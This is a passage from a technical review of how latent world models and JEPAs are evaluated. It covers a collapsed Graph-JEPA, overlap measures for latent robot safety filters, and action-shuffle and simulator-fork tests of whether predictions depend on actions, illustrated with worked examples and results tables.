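| Trained Graph-JEPA | 0.00 | 0% |
| Average of the visible parts' text vectors, with no training | 14.281 | 99.3% |
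| BM25, a standard keyword search on the text | 14.335 | 99.7% |
| A predictor with the same architecture, trained directly on the text vectors | 14.220 | 98.9% |

The keyword search shows that the text contains the answer, and the simple average shows that the frozen text vectors do too. The trained predictor shows that a network can learn the task and that the scoring code can detect when it has. It doesn't identify the faulty component, because its input features and the rest of its pipeline differ from the Graph-JEPA's. The controls also used a different language model for the text vectors, but with the Graph-JEPA's own vectors the simple average still recovered 13.865 bits, or 96.4% of the maximum.

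In an earlier version of the test, the positive control matched the Graph-JEPA's score to four decimal places because both were the same configuration. The code now rejects any control whose score is within 0.001 bits of the tested model's.

The usual rank check missed the failure because it measured the candidate latents, which had an effective rank of 18.1, instead of the model's predictions, which had an effective rank of only 1.9. The model made nearly the same prediction for 4,000 different questions. The probe also missed the failure because it used the encoder's latents instead of the predictions, and because identifying a paper's field takes much less information than picking out one paper from 57,903.

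### Why remembering only the category is optimal

The predictor receives a label that specifies which part is hidden. Suppose the encoder maps all claims to a vector γ₁, all methods to γ₂ and all results to γ₃, regardless of the paper. The predictor can then use the label to output the matching vector with zero error. This is a global optimum, just like the constant latent, but the latents vary between parts, so a check for a constant output won't detect the collapse.

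An encoder that preserves the identity of every paper can also reach zero error if the visible parts determine the hidden one, which the controls suggest is nearly true here. The loss can therefore be equally low whether the latent carries 14.4 bits of information or none. At the category-only optimum, the predictions for the three categories are three points in a plane, so they vary in at most two directions, which is consistent with the measured rank of 1.9. In the trained latents, 99.61% of the variance depended on the category and 0.39% on the paper.

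The proof doesn't show that training must reach this solution. The rank was already low before training, so the model may never have learned to distinguish between papers. A world model can take the same shortcut if its predictor receives a task label or camera number that the encoder can infer from the target image. Measuring the rank of the predictions as well as the latents is an easy way to check for this shortcut.

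Several obvious remedies failed. Rescaling the inputs so that they varied equally in all directions increased the share of variance due to differences between papers 25-fold, but the score stayed at zero. Adding a variance regularizer to the target or changing how the model combined nodes also left the score at zero. The proof explains why rescaling failed. The category-only solution still has zero error as long as the encoder can recognize the category.

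Rabby and Auer then subtracted each category's average from the targets, so that knowing the category no longer helped. They also used a contrastive loss, which requires a prediction to be closer to its own target than to other targets in the same training batch. The new model recovered 14.377 of 14.379 bits. A shorter run recovered 14.359 bits. Switching only its loss back to ordinary regression cut this to 0.307 bits, even though the training error fell to about 10⁻²⁵.

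The loss clearly matters a lot in the repaired version. The subtraction seems to matter much less, since a contrastive run without it reached 14.289 bits. But a contrastive loss recovered nothing in the original version, so some other difference between the versions probably matters too. The learning-rate schedule alone made a difference of 1.337 bits in one comparison.

### Why the repaired score was not evidence of reasoning

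The graph was meant to represent the reasoning in a paper, such as how a method leads to a result that supports a claim. But in the part of the graph used for this task, every method was linked to its paper's result, and every result was linked to each of the paper's claims. Anyone who knows how many nodes of each type a paper has can draw these links without reading it, so the links add no information beyond the text of the nodes.

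The graph has 57,903 links from methods to results, exactly one per paper, and 251,938 links from results to claims, exactly one per claim. The near-perfect score therefore shows that the model can match parts of the same paper, which averaging does almost as well without any training. The score isn't evidence that the model has learned from the structure of an argument.

Across ten configurations, the retrieval score showed no reliable relationship with the score on a separate probe meant to test reasoning (rank correlation −0.24). The configuration with the lowest retrieval score, 11.808 bits, had the highest probe score, 0.985, so choosing the model with the most bits would have missed the one that did best on the probe. Ten related runs are too few to show that the two scores are independent.

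Rabby and Auer also tried to predict whether a piece of evidence supports or challenges a claim, which the template didn't determine. Among the evidence that challenged a claim, 25.96% of entries were exact duplicates, above the 20% limit they had set before training. These included one placeholder text that appeared 3,031 times. A classifier that used only the similarity between the claim and the evidence reached an AUROC of 0.854, so a model could do well by recognizing filler text. With the support and challenge links left in the graph, the AUROC was 1, because the type of link revealed the answer. Without those links, it fell back to 0.854.

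The study covers one collection of papers, and its version of Graph-JEPA did worse than the published one on a standard benchmark (0.686 against 0.874), so the study is weak evidence about how often Graph-JEPAs fail in this way. How often they fail doesn't affect the argument about the loss or the finding that a model can pass both usual checks and still score zero.

### Losing the distinctions that safety needs

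A latent safety filter can fail even when the latent preserves most of the scene. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent, the filter has to treat them alike, so it must either accept the dangerous action or refuse the safe one.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this problem with a quantity called overlap. It groups recorded actions, each labeled safe or hazardous, into cells with similar latents and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous action.

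Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells. One cell has 50 safe actions and no hazards, another has 30 safe actions and one hazard, and the last has 20 safe actions and ten hazards. The overlap is (30 + 20) / 100 = 50%.

To accept no hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with all the safe actions in that cell. Two cells here contain hazards, and refusing only those two means refusing exactly 50% of the safe actions. The overlap is therefore the lowest refusal rate that such a filter can achieve on these data without accepting a hazard.

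The experiment used a ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block in a random position. The encoders received two camera images plus the ball's position and speed, so only the images showed where the block was. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues compared three latents. The planner latent came from a world model trained without safety labels, the joint latent from a world model that also learned to predict the labels, and the safety latent from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

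They then trained a classifier on each latent and used held-out hazards to set its threshold so that it would accept about 2% of new hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, and the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other.

| | Planner latent | Joint latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
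| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters met the 2% target overall, but the filter on the planner latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. It still met the target because most hazards involved the walls, and the ball's position was enough to avoid those. It missed block hazards because the block was practically absent from the latent, though visible in the images. In the scene pairs, moving the block changed the planner latent by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped.

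The difference also affected the robot's performance. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the filter on the safety latent, the planner still reached 72% of the goals, and wall and block collisions fell to 6% and 1%. The filters on the planner and joint latents reduced wall collisions further, to 1% or less, but they stopped the ball so often that the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals.

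Overlap depends heavily on cell size. The main results used 100 groups of latents and nine groups of actions. With 200 groups of latents, the planner latent's overlap fell to 84–86% and the safety latent's to 37%. With one recorded action per cell, overlap would be zero for any latent, even a useless one. So overlap is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but a single value isn't enough to show that a latent is useful.

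The overlap also isn't a lower limit on the share of safe actions a trained classifier refuses, because the classifier can make different decisions within a cell. The classifier on the planner latent refused 30.2% of the safe actions, although that latent's overlap was 96%. Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of the latent because they depend on the classifier too. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of the safe actions when it received the full true state, more than it refused when it received the safety latent.

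Mootz and colleagues computed the overlap on the same recorded actions that they used to train the safety encoder, so memorization could have lowered the encoder's overlap. A check on new data suggests that memorization wasn't a major factor. In that check, a filter with one decision per cell refused 42–44% of the safe test actions and accepted just over 1% of the hazards. The results come from only one maze and one world model. The safety encoder also learned only from labels for walls and blocks, so its low overlap is no evidence that it would preserve information about a hazard nobody had labeled.

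## Testing whether a world model uses its actions

A latent can preserve everything in a scene while the predictor ignores the action. The usual test is the action shuffle, which replaces the recorded actions with actions from other episodes. It needs no retraining or simulator, so a team can run it on any model for which it has recorded data.

Planning success is a poor test of whether a world model uses its actions, because a robot can complete some tasks by accident. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* that random actions succeeded in 43% of episodes on Cube and 30% on TwoRoom. A model trained with nothing to prevent collapse succeeded in 44% and 37%, respectively. Accidental success probably explains why the collapsed version of LeWorldModel still solved almost half of the Cube episodes.

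### The procedure

1. Freeze the trained model and choose held-out episodes.
2. Encode the current observation and the recorded next one, and keep both latents fixed.
3. Predict the next latent with the recorded action, and measure the error against the recorded future.
4. Replace the action, change nothing else, and measure the error against the same recorded future.
5. Average the difference between the two errors over many transitions, and repeat for predictions several steps ahead.

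If a model generates its predictions from random noise, both predictions need the same noise. Other inputs can also reveal the action. For example, a robot model may receive the joint positions expected over the next few steps, which follow from the planned actions. If these positions stay the same when the action is replaced, the model can predict well without using the action itself. *CheckVLA* (2026), which tests a world model for a mobile robot, changes the expected positions to match each replacement action. Because both inputs change together, the test can't show which one the model uses.

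The result can also depend on how many steps ahead the model predicts. In *Probing LeWM* (2026), a project page on LeWorldModel, prediction error was 30–40% lower with real actions than with shuffled ones for the first five steps, but the gap had closed by step ten. Accumulated errors may have hidden the effect of the actions by then. A team that tested only ten steps ahead would have concluded that the model ignores its actions.

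Some teams measure how much the prediction changes instead of how much worse it gets. This test is weaker because a model can respond strongly to an action and still get its effect wrong. *Magic-W0* (2026) uses both measures on a robot model that predicts geometry, motion and features of the future scene. Replacing the actions changed all three outputs. Adding noise to the real actions raised the error on the future features from 0.0741 to 0.0828, so the actions carried some useful information.

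### How much worse the predictions should get

Let m(s, a) be the average next state after action a in state s, and let m(s) be the average of m(s, a) over the actions recorded in that state. Random noise adds an error N that no model can avoid. The average variance of the action's effect within a state is

V = average of (m(s, a) − m(s))²

The best model that ignores the action predicts m(s), so its error is N + V. A perfect model that receives a replacement action a′ predicts m(s, a′), and its average error is

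N + (m(s, a′) − m(s, a))²

Wang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for latents. If a′ is drawn independently from the actions recorded in the same state, m(s, a′) and m(s, a) both vary around m(s) with variance V, so the average squared gap between them is 2V. A perfect model given a shuffled action therefore predicts less accurately than the best model given no action, because its input is misleading.

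For the dot on a line, whose position changes by 0.1 to the left or right plus some noise, V is 0.1² = 0.01. Half the time, the shuffled action matches the real one and the error stays at 0.0025. The other half, the prediction is off by a further 0.2 and the error is 0.2² + 0.0025 = 0.0425. The average error is 0.0225, compared with 0.0125 for the best model that ignores the action.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves this relationship for any input to a prediction task. It also shows that averaging a perfect model's predictions over n independent replacements reduces the excess error to V(1 + 1/n). With ten replacements, the dot's error is 0.0135. As n grows, the error approaches that of the best action-blind model, so a team with a good model can estimate that error without training a second model.

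Real models fall between these cases. Suppose a model predicts x + 0.1ca, where c = 1 is the correct response to the action and c = 0 is no response. Its error is 0.0025 + 0.01(1 − c)² with real actions and 0.0025 + 0.01(1 + c²) with shuffled ones. The difference is 0.02c, or 2cV, so a model with half the correct response shows half the expected increase. A model that overreacts, with c = 1.5, shows an increase of 3V, but its predictions with real actions are only as accurate as those of a model with c = 0.5. If c is negative, shuffling improves the predictions. This can happen when a data set uses the opposite sign for a command.

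The percentage increase in error can be misleading. The shuffle raises the perfect model's error on the dot by 800%. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.05, the error would go from 0.04 to 0.06, an increase of only 50%, even though the model would use the action just as well.

The factor of two also depends on where the replacement action comes from. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) explains that an unrestricted shuffle measures this quantity only if the inputs are independent. They are independent for the dot but not in expert data, where the state may nearly determine the action and leave V close to zero. V can also be zero in the images even when the action has a real effect. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026), 41.53% of shuffled actions led to exactly the same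 image as the real action from the same simulator state.

### The cost in bits

Some world models output a probability for every possible next state, and their training minimizes the log loss, −log p(s′ | s, a). The lowest possible average loss is the conditional entropy H(S′ | S, A), which is the uncertainty about the next state that remains given the state and the action. Without the action, the lowest possible loss is H(S′ | S). The cost of ignoring actions is therefore

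H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A) = I(S′; A | S)

This is the conditional mutual information between the action and the next state, or how much the action tells us about the next state when we already know the current one. Without noise, we could infer the push exactly from the dot's next position, and ignoring the push would lose one bit of information. With the example's noise, the loss is about 0.91 bits, because a left push occasionally looks like a right one.

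Shuffling the actions raises log loss by an amount that depends on the noise. For the dot, a perfect model's loss rises by about 5.8 bits, and halving the standard deviation of the noise would quadruple this increase. The increase can be very large because a confident model given the wrong action assigns almost no probability to what happened, and log loss has no upper limit.

### Which action to substitute

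The errors below are for a perfect model of the dot, whose error with the real action is 0.0025.

| Replacement | Error | What an increase can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0125 | The model needs some action information | Zero may be a real command, or an input the model has never received |
| Mean action | 0.0125 | The same | The mean of two sensible actions may make no sense |
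| Another episode's action | 0.0225 | The model depends on which action it receives | The action may be unrealistic in this state |
| Negated action | 0.0425 | The model has learned the action's direction | Some commands have no opposite |
| Same actions in reverse order | No change in final position | The model uses the order of the actions | The order may not matter |

The zero action and the mean action are the same for the dot, but they can differ a lot for a robot. If commands specify positions, a zero command moves the arm to the origin. If a car can steer left or right around an obstacle, the mean action may drive straight into it. An action taken from another episode avoids this problem because it was carried out in that episode.

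Reversing the order of the actions is a useful test when order matters, such as when a gripper must close before lifting. It doesn't change the dot's final position, because the pushes add up to the same total, so an unchanged score would be correct there. *CheckVLA* uses more targeted replacements, including a shift in time and a flipped gripper command, which can show whether a model has learned one part of the action but not another.

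### Training a second model without actions

Another common check is to train a second model without actions, or with shuffled ones, and compare its error with the original's. This measures how much actions help a model of that kind, whereas shuffling the actions given to an already trained model tests whether that model depends on them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the two are still comparable, because with perfect models retraining gives V and shuffling a trained model's actions gives 2V.

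With real networks, it can be informative when shuffling the actions and training a second model without them give conflicting results. Suppose shuffling worsens the original model's predictions, but the second model does just as well as the original. Then the original probably uses the action mainly as a source of information that the state also contains. If the second model does much worse despite equal tuning, the original must be getting something useful from its actions.

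*Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) made this comparison for a model that predicts by looking up similar past situations. In two of the three versions, searching only for cases with a similar action didn't improve next-step predictions, and in one of them it made long-term predictions worse.

*CheckVLA* cautions that a control trained on shuffled actions doesn't by itself show that the original model uses its actions after training. It adds a test that runs two different actions from the same restored simulator snapshot and has the model predict the outcome of each. The test compares the total error when each prediction is matched with its own outcome to the total when the outcomes are swapped. For a perfect model of the dot, given a left push and a right push, the total is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 when matched and 2 × 0.0425 = 0.085 when swapped. A model that ignores the action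 makes the same prediction twice, so swapping the outcomes doesn't change its total error.

### Using the action and getting it right

A clear increase in error shows that a model uses its action input, but not that its prediction for the replacement action is correct, because the recording contains only the outcome of the original action. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested correctness by running 1,750 action sequences in a simulator and comparing the path of the robot's hand in each generated video with its path in the simulator.

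They tested six models trained on expert demonstrations. The path error, which combines position and rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035 m on actions the expert hadn't taken. For comparison, their method of reading the hand's position from a video was off by about 0.003 m on average. The share of visibly broken videos also rose, by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points. Testing these models only on recorded actions would have made them look better than they were.

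A random replacement may also be too easy to tell apart from the real action. Wang and colleagues took 10,000 transitions per environment and searched near each recorded action for another that gave a lower prediction error. In several settings, they found one for a substantial share of the transitions. When they ran these actions in a simulator, the outcomes differed on average from the recorded ones, so a planner trying to reach the recorded outcome would choose the wrong action.

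Some of this is unavoidable, because the search can pick an action that makes up for any error in the prediction. Even with a perfect model of the dot, an action of 1.3 would fit better than the true action of 1 if noise had moved the dot a further 0.03. But the problem seems to affect planning. Adding a penalty for these mistakes during training raised one model's success rate from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of TwoRoom and from 66.0% to 71.4% on Reacher.

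Passing a shuffle test also doesn't show that a model will make the same prediction when a command is rewritten in a different format, as *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) points out.

### Shuffled actions in video world models

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, ran an action shuffle on models that generate video of a robot arm. Each model received one real frame and a sequence of actions, and generated the frames that followed. The control repeated this with each clip's actions replaced by those of a different clip, keeping the random noise the same and using the same mismatched pairs for every model.

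The models were tested on 2,000 held-out clips from the data set used for training and on 479 recordings from other robot setups. The last column below is approximate because it is the error multiplied by the percentage increase.

| Models | Test videos | Pixel error with real actions (× 1,000) | Increase with shuffled actions | Approximate size of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 608 million parameters | In distribution | 11.2–11.7 | 98–102% | 11–12 |
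| 608 million parameters | Other setups | 29.1–34.2 | 21–26% | 6–9 |
| 64 million parameters | In distribution | 13.1–14.3 | 62–77% | 8–11 |
| 64 million parameters | Other setups | 27.5–31.5 | 20–23% | 6–7 |

All the models clearly used their actions. Replacing the actions increased the error by about a third less on the other setups in absolute terms. The percentage increase was only about a quarter as large, mostly because the original errors were so much larger there. Part of the absolute drop could come from the choice of replacements. On the other setups, they came from the same task, such as closing a drawer, so they were probably more like the real actions. The generated videos were also longer, at 29 frames instead of nine.

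A second control passed the real frames through the encoder and decoder without predicting anything. The error was 0.14 to 0.43 on the same scale, so image compression explains very little of the error in the table.

The size of the increase is hard to interpret. During training, Scardecchia and Yang replaced the action with a special "no action" input 10% of the time. When generating video, they used this input to exaggerate the action's effect, a common technique. This may also have exaggerated the penalty for a wrong action, much as a value of c above 1 does for the dot. The same input could provide an action-blind baseline without retraining.

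### An action term that training left near zero

Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, built a JEPA in which the size of the action's influence is visible in the weights. The matrix that drives its predictions is

H(a) = H₀ + aH₁

where H₀ describes how the latent changes without an action and H₁ describes what the action adds. The action a is a whole number from −2 to 2. After ordinary training on recorded futures, H₁ was only about 0.03 times the size of H₀, so the model had almost no response to its actions.

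Radha and Goktas explain that the recorded future already contains the action's effect, so the predictor can match it without using the action. This explanation is incomplete, because the predictor doesn't receive the future as an input, and ignoring the action still adds V to its loss. V is small only if the earlier observations reveal the action, the action has little effect, or the encoder leaves the effect out of the latent.

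They solved this by training on counterfactual targets. They took the simulator's current state, ran a new random sequence of actions from it, and trained the model to predict the latent of the resulting future. The ratio of H₁ to H₀ rose to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over three training runs. Drawing the actions at random also removes any link between the state and the action, which may account for much of the improvement. The method needs a simulator, so it won't work with ordinary video alone.

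A large H₁ doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the right effect, so the predictions were also tested. A linear classifier was used to predict from the predicted latent whether a hidden velocity would be positive five steps later. The comparison model used an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with the same number of parameters and the same counterfactual training.

| Actions given to the model | UWM-JEPA accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
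|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.770 | 0.530 |
| None | 0.733 | 0.530 |
| Shuffled | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Wrong | 0.639 | 0.530 |

As expected, UWM-JEPA was less accurate with no actions than with the correct ones, and least accurate with misleading ones. But most of its advantage over always guessing the more common answer didn't depend on the actions. That baseline has an accuracy of 0.530, which the model beat by 24 percentage points with the correct actions and by 20 with none.

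The LSTM gave the same answer for all 500 test examples, so its constant score doesn't show that it ignored its actions. A model that fails completely can't get worse when the actions are shuffled. A larger LSTM gives a better clue to what went wrong, because its predictor lost information that its encoder had kept. The classifier reached 0.867 on latents that the encoder computed from the real future, but only 0.479 on latents that the model predicted with the correct actions.

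Radha and Goktas also ran a positive control, an LSTM trained directly to give the answer. Its accuracy was 0.960 with correct actions and 0.867 with wrong ones, so the task was solvable and an LSTM could use the actions. The LSTM was far more accurate than UWM-JEPA, but wrong actions lowered its accuracy by less, 9 percentage points compared with 13.

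## When an action shuffle gives the wrong verdict

An action shuffle can fail a good model or pass a bad one. If an action has no visible effect, even a perfect model will appear to ignore it. A model whose predictions change strongly with every action will pass, even if it gets the effects backwards. The most useful remedy is to run each action from the same simulator state and compare the real outcome with the model's prediction.

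### The action may have no visible effect

In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Arjun Subramanian trained small JEPAs on a simulated soft disk or bar made of particles. The action sets the position and force of a push. The images record the material's density and velocity on a 64 × 64 grid.

An ordinary shuffle suggested that the models did not use their actions. In four training runs, replacing the action changed the prediction error by between −0.010% and +0.039%. Four matching models trained without actions did about as well, and two of them had a lower error ten steps ahead than their counterparts trained with actions.

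Subramanian forked the simulator to find out where the action's effect disappeared. At 3,000 points in held-out episodes, one copy ran the recorded action and the other ran an action from a different episode. The particles moved differently in the two copies, but the median difference in position after one step was less than a thousandth of a pixel. In 41.5% of the pairs, the two images were identical, because the images round off positions and velocities. The simulator also damps motion quickly, so 32.7% of the pairs still had identical images five steps later. When the images are identical, no model can tell the two outcomes apart, so an unchanged score on these pairs isn't evidence against the model.

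That was only part of the explanation. Subramanian also used two of the trained models to examine the 579 pairs whose images differed most. For each pair, he divided the squared change in the model's prediction by the squared change in the latent of the real outcome. The median ratio was 0.0051 for one model and 0.0217 for the other. Taking square roots, the predictions typically moved only about 7% and 15% as far as the real latents. Overall, the predictions varied more than the real latents, so a difference in scale doesn't explain the weak response.

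As a positive control, Subramanian kept the action fixed and shifted the current latent in a random direction, by the distance between the real outcomes. The squared change in the prediction was 190 and 53 times as large as when the action changed, so the predictors could respond to their inputs. However, multiplying 190 by 0.0051 gives 0.97, and 53 by 0.0217 gives 1.15, so the predictors seem to have passed on the shift at roughly its original size. A model that just copies its input would do the same, so this control is less informative than the large ratios make it seem.

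The ordinary shuffle was also too insensitive to judge these models. On the visible pairs, the typical squared difference between the real outcomes was 0.000413 for one model and 0.000135 for the other, while their average prediction errors were about 0.077 and 0.070. If the models had responded perfectly to the action and their other errors had stayed the same, shuffling would have raised their average prediction errors by only about 0.5% and 0.2%. A team that treated any increase below 1% as no change would have failed the models even if they had responded perfectly.

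The fork results cover two trained models and one simulator with a weak push. It is unclear how strongly the same architecture would respond if the action mattered more in its training data.

The same study shows why it also helps to probe the data behind the latents. Probes on the latents failed to identify which of three stiffness levels the object had, as did probes on the original images. Probes on the particles' full mechanical state did little better than chance. A small network given the material parameters themselves was right every time. The short episodes probably didn't reveal the stiffness clearly enough, so its absence from the latent doesn't show that the encoder discarded it.

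The remedy is to check whether the action changes the physical state, then the image, then the target latent, before judging the predictor. *Do-JEPA* (2026) compares each action with doing nothing, starting from the same state and using the same random noise. It counts a pair as responsive only if the object moves by more than about 2 pixels in Push-T or 2 mm in a second environment. However, exactly forking a state in this way requires a simulator, as *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) acknowledges about its own fork-based measure.

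### The state may give away the action

A model can also fit expert data by learning what the expert usually does next instead of what each action causes, as Nam and colleagues argue. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, no comparison with the recorded outcomes can show which of the two the model learned.

Suppose the expert in the earlier dot-on-a-line example always pushes the dot towards zero. Let s be +1 when the dot is to the right of zero and −1 when it is to the left, so the recorded action is always a = −s. The table compares three models, assuming the dot is on each side half the time.

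| Model | Prediction | Error on recorded actions | Error after a shuffle | Error on the action the expert never takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | x + 0.1a | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| Ignores the action | x − 0.1s | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| Has the direction backwards | x − 0.3s − 0.2a | 0.0025 | 0.0825 | 0.3625 |

All three models make the same prediction for every recorded transition, so more data from this expert can't separate them. The shuffle identifies the model that ignores its action, but it produces the largest increase for the model that has the direction backwards, so that model looks the most action-dependent. Only the last column shows which model is right, and computing it requires outcomes that the log doesn't contain. Swapping actions only between identical states doesn't help, because each state comes with only one action.

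Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a general version for linear dynamics:

z′ = Az + Ba + noise

Here z is the state, A describes how it changes without an action, and B describes what the action adds. If the expert always chooses a = Kz, then z′ = (A + BK)z + noise. The data determine A + BK, but many pairs of A and B give the same sum. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes the same problem in models that infer actions from video. When the policy is deterministic, the part that predicts the next frame can ignore the inferred action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) also concludes that demonstrations alone don't generally reveal the effects of actions.

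Adding random noise to the expert's actions makes A and B recoverable in principle, but a little noise may not be enough. Suppose there is one action dimension, the noise has standard deviation σ, and an otherwise correct model's predictions are off by d times the difference between the action and the expert's usual action in that state. This adds d²σ² to the squared error on the log, and d² on test actions that vary around the usual one with a standard deviation of 1. The added squared error is therefore 1/σ² times as large on the test actions as on the log, which is 100 times for σ = 0.1 and about 11 times for σ = 0.3.

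This calculation shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will produce one. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on simulated data with four kinds of nonlinear observation. Without noise, the networks' predictions were good for recorded actions and bad for other actions. With more noise, their predictions for other actions improved, and a planner that used them ended up much closer to its goals. The theory assumes that each observation reveals the full state, which a single camera image often doesn't.

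Nam and colleagues looked for this problem in models trained on ordinary benchmarks. They kept the state fixed, tried a set of replacement actions and measured how far the prediction moved. In all four environments, the prediction moved less in regions where the task strongly constrained the expert's behavior, such as the approach to the block in Push-T. They caution that a small response isn't necessarily wrong. An action may really have less effect in some places, and a fork could check whether it does.

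The image encoder was probably part of the reason the Push-T model failed to steer around the block, and predicting the expert's behavior may not have been the main reason. Nam and colleagues trained other predictors on the true positions of the objects instead of images. These predictors planned at least as well on the steering task as on Push-T, even though their training data came from the same expert. But even they did worse on tasks that needed precise contact, where their prediction error was often 10 to 1,000 times higher.

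### Shuffling among similar states

An unrestricted shuffle also creates combinations that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status, where shuffling pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions about pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* adds the example of retired children. For a robot, the equivalent might be a grasping motion with nothing in reach.

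Shuffling actions can create combinations of state and action that are missing from the training data, so a large error may come from the unfamiliar combination instead of the action itself. Hooker and Mentch showed this with simulated data where they set the true weight of each input. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the shuffle made random forests and neural networks appear to rely on them more than on three other inputs with the same weight. With independent inputs, the ranking was correct. Linear regression ranked the inputs correctly in both cases, so the problem comes from combining correlated inputs with a flexible model. World models trained on expert data are usually flexible and have correlated inputs.

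Statisticians address this by swapping actions only between cases with the same state. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. It works when there are few possible states, but two camera images are almost never identical. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, explain that people often group similar states into bins instead. Binning loses the test's guarantee against false positives because the states within a bin still differ. Good bins are also hard to choose when the state has many dimensions.

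Their own method makes some shuffles more likely than others. It requires an estimate of q(a | s), the probability of each action in each state. The probability of each shuffle is proportional to the product of q over all the new state-action pairs.

For example, suppose a robot moves right with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.5 in state B. The log contains a right move in A and a left move in B. Keeping the actions where they are has weight 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and swapping them has weight 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The method therefore swaps them 10% of the time, while an ordinary shuffle would swap them half the time.

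To test a world model, a team can compute its prediction error with the recorded actions and with M shuffled copies:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies with an error at least as low) / (1 + M)

If the model does worse with all 99 shuffled copies than with the recorded actions, p is 0.01. This is evidence that the recorded actions contain information about the outcome beyond what the state provides, and that the model uses some of it. With a deterministic expert, every permitted shuffle leaves the actions unchanged, so p is 1 for every model. That is sensible, because we can't tell from these data whether a model uses such information.

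Berrett and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous data, no test can limit false positives in every possible case and still be better than chance at detecting a real effect, so some extra assumption is needed. Knowing q is enough. A team may be able to get q from the policy itself if a learned policy produced the log, but has to estimate it if a human operator did. Berrett and colleagues show that small errors in q raise the false-positive rate only slightly.

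The method also assumes independent cases, so neighboring frames of one episode don't count as separate evidence. The state must also include whatever guided the choice of action. If a human operator steers around an obstacle that the robot's camera can't see, the action may predict the next image partly because it reveals the obstacle.

### Expert actions make the test too easy

The replacement actions in a shuffle usually come from the same expert as the originals. A planner or a half-trained policy will try many actions that the expert never would. WorldEcho, the test by Chen and colleagues, therefore compares five kinds of action sequence:

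| Kind | Where the actions come from |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The expert's own actions in this situation |
| Cross-state replay | The expert's actions from a different starting state |
| Local perturbation | The expert's actions with small changes |
| Policy rollout | A learned policy |
| Feasible-space sampling | The full range of actions the robot can carry out |

Cross-state replay substitutes actions much as an action shuffle does, but it compares the prediction with the right outcome. The simulator runs every sequence, including those that fail at the task, from the model's starting state.

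The main score is the error in the path of the robot's hand, provided the generated video passes four checks of visual quality, such as whether the robot's arm stays intact. A video that fails any check gets a fixed penalty instead. On actions outside the expert's repertoire, this combined error rose by 0.022 to 0.048 m across six models trained on expert data.

Part of the figure comes from the penalty, so it isn't the distance by which the hand missed. The combined score can also hide a model's strengths. One version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest path error in the main comparison, 0.0127 m, but a much worse combined score of 0.0445 because 11% of its videos failed the visual checks. It's better to report both parts of the score.

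When Chen and colleagues added the other kinds of action to the training set, the combined error fell by between 19% and 48%, depending on the model. They also trained their own model on pairs of trajectories that shared a starting observation but had different actions, with an extra loss term that penalized errors in the predicted difference between the two outcomes. On ten tasks, this cut the combined error from 0.0264 to 0.0214.

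They then used their full model to improve the policies of real robots. The robots' final success rates on four tasks were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than with a rival world model trained only on expert data. With 25 trials per result, that is three to six more successes. The two world models differed in more than their training data, so this is weak evidence that any single change helped. The result fits a broader comparison, *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which found that how well a world model followed the requested actions mattered more for success than its visual quality.

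### The response may point the wrong way

Min and colleagues separate correct responses from strong but wrong ones by running several actions from the same state. Let zⱼ be the latent of the real outcome of action j and pⱼ the model's prediction. Let z̄ and p̄ be their averages over all the actions from that state. The average squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

average ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

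The first term on the right is the shared error, which is the same for every action. The second is the action-specific error, which measures how wrong the model is about differences between actions.

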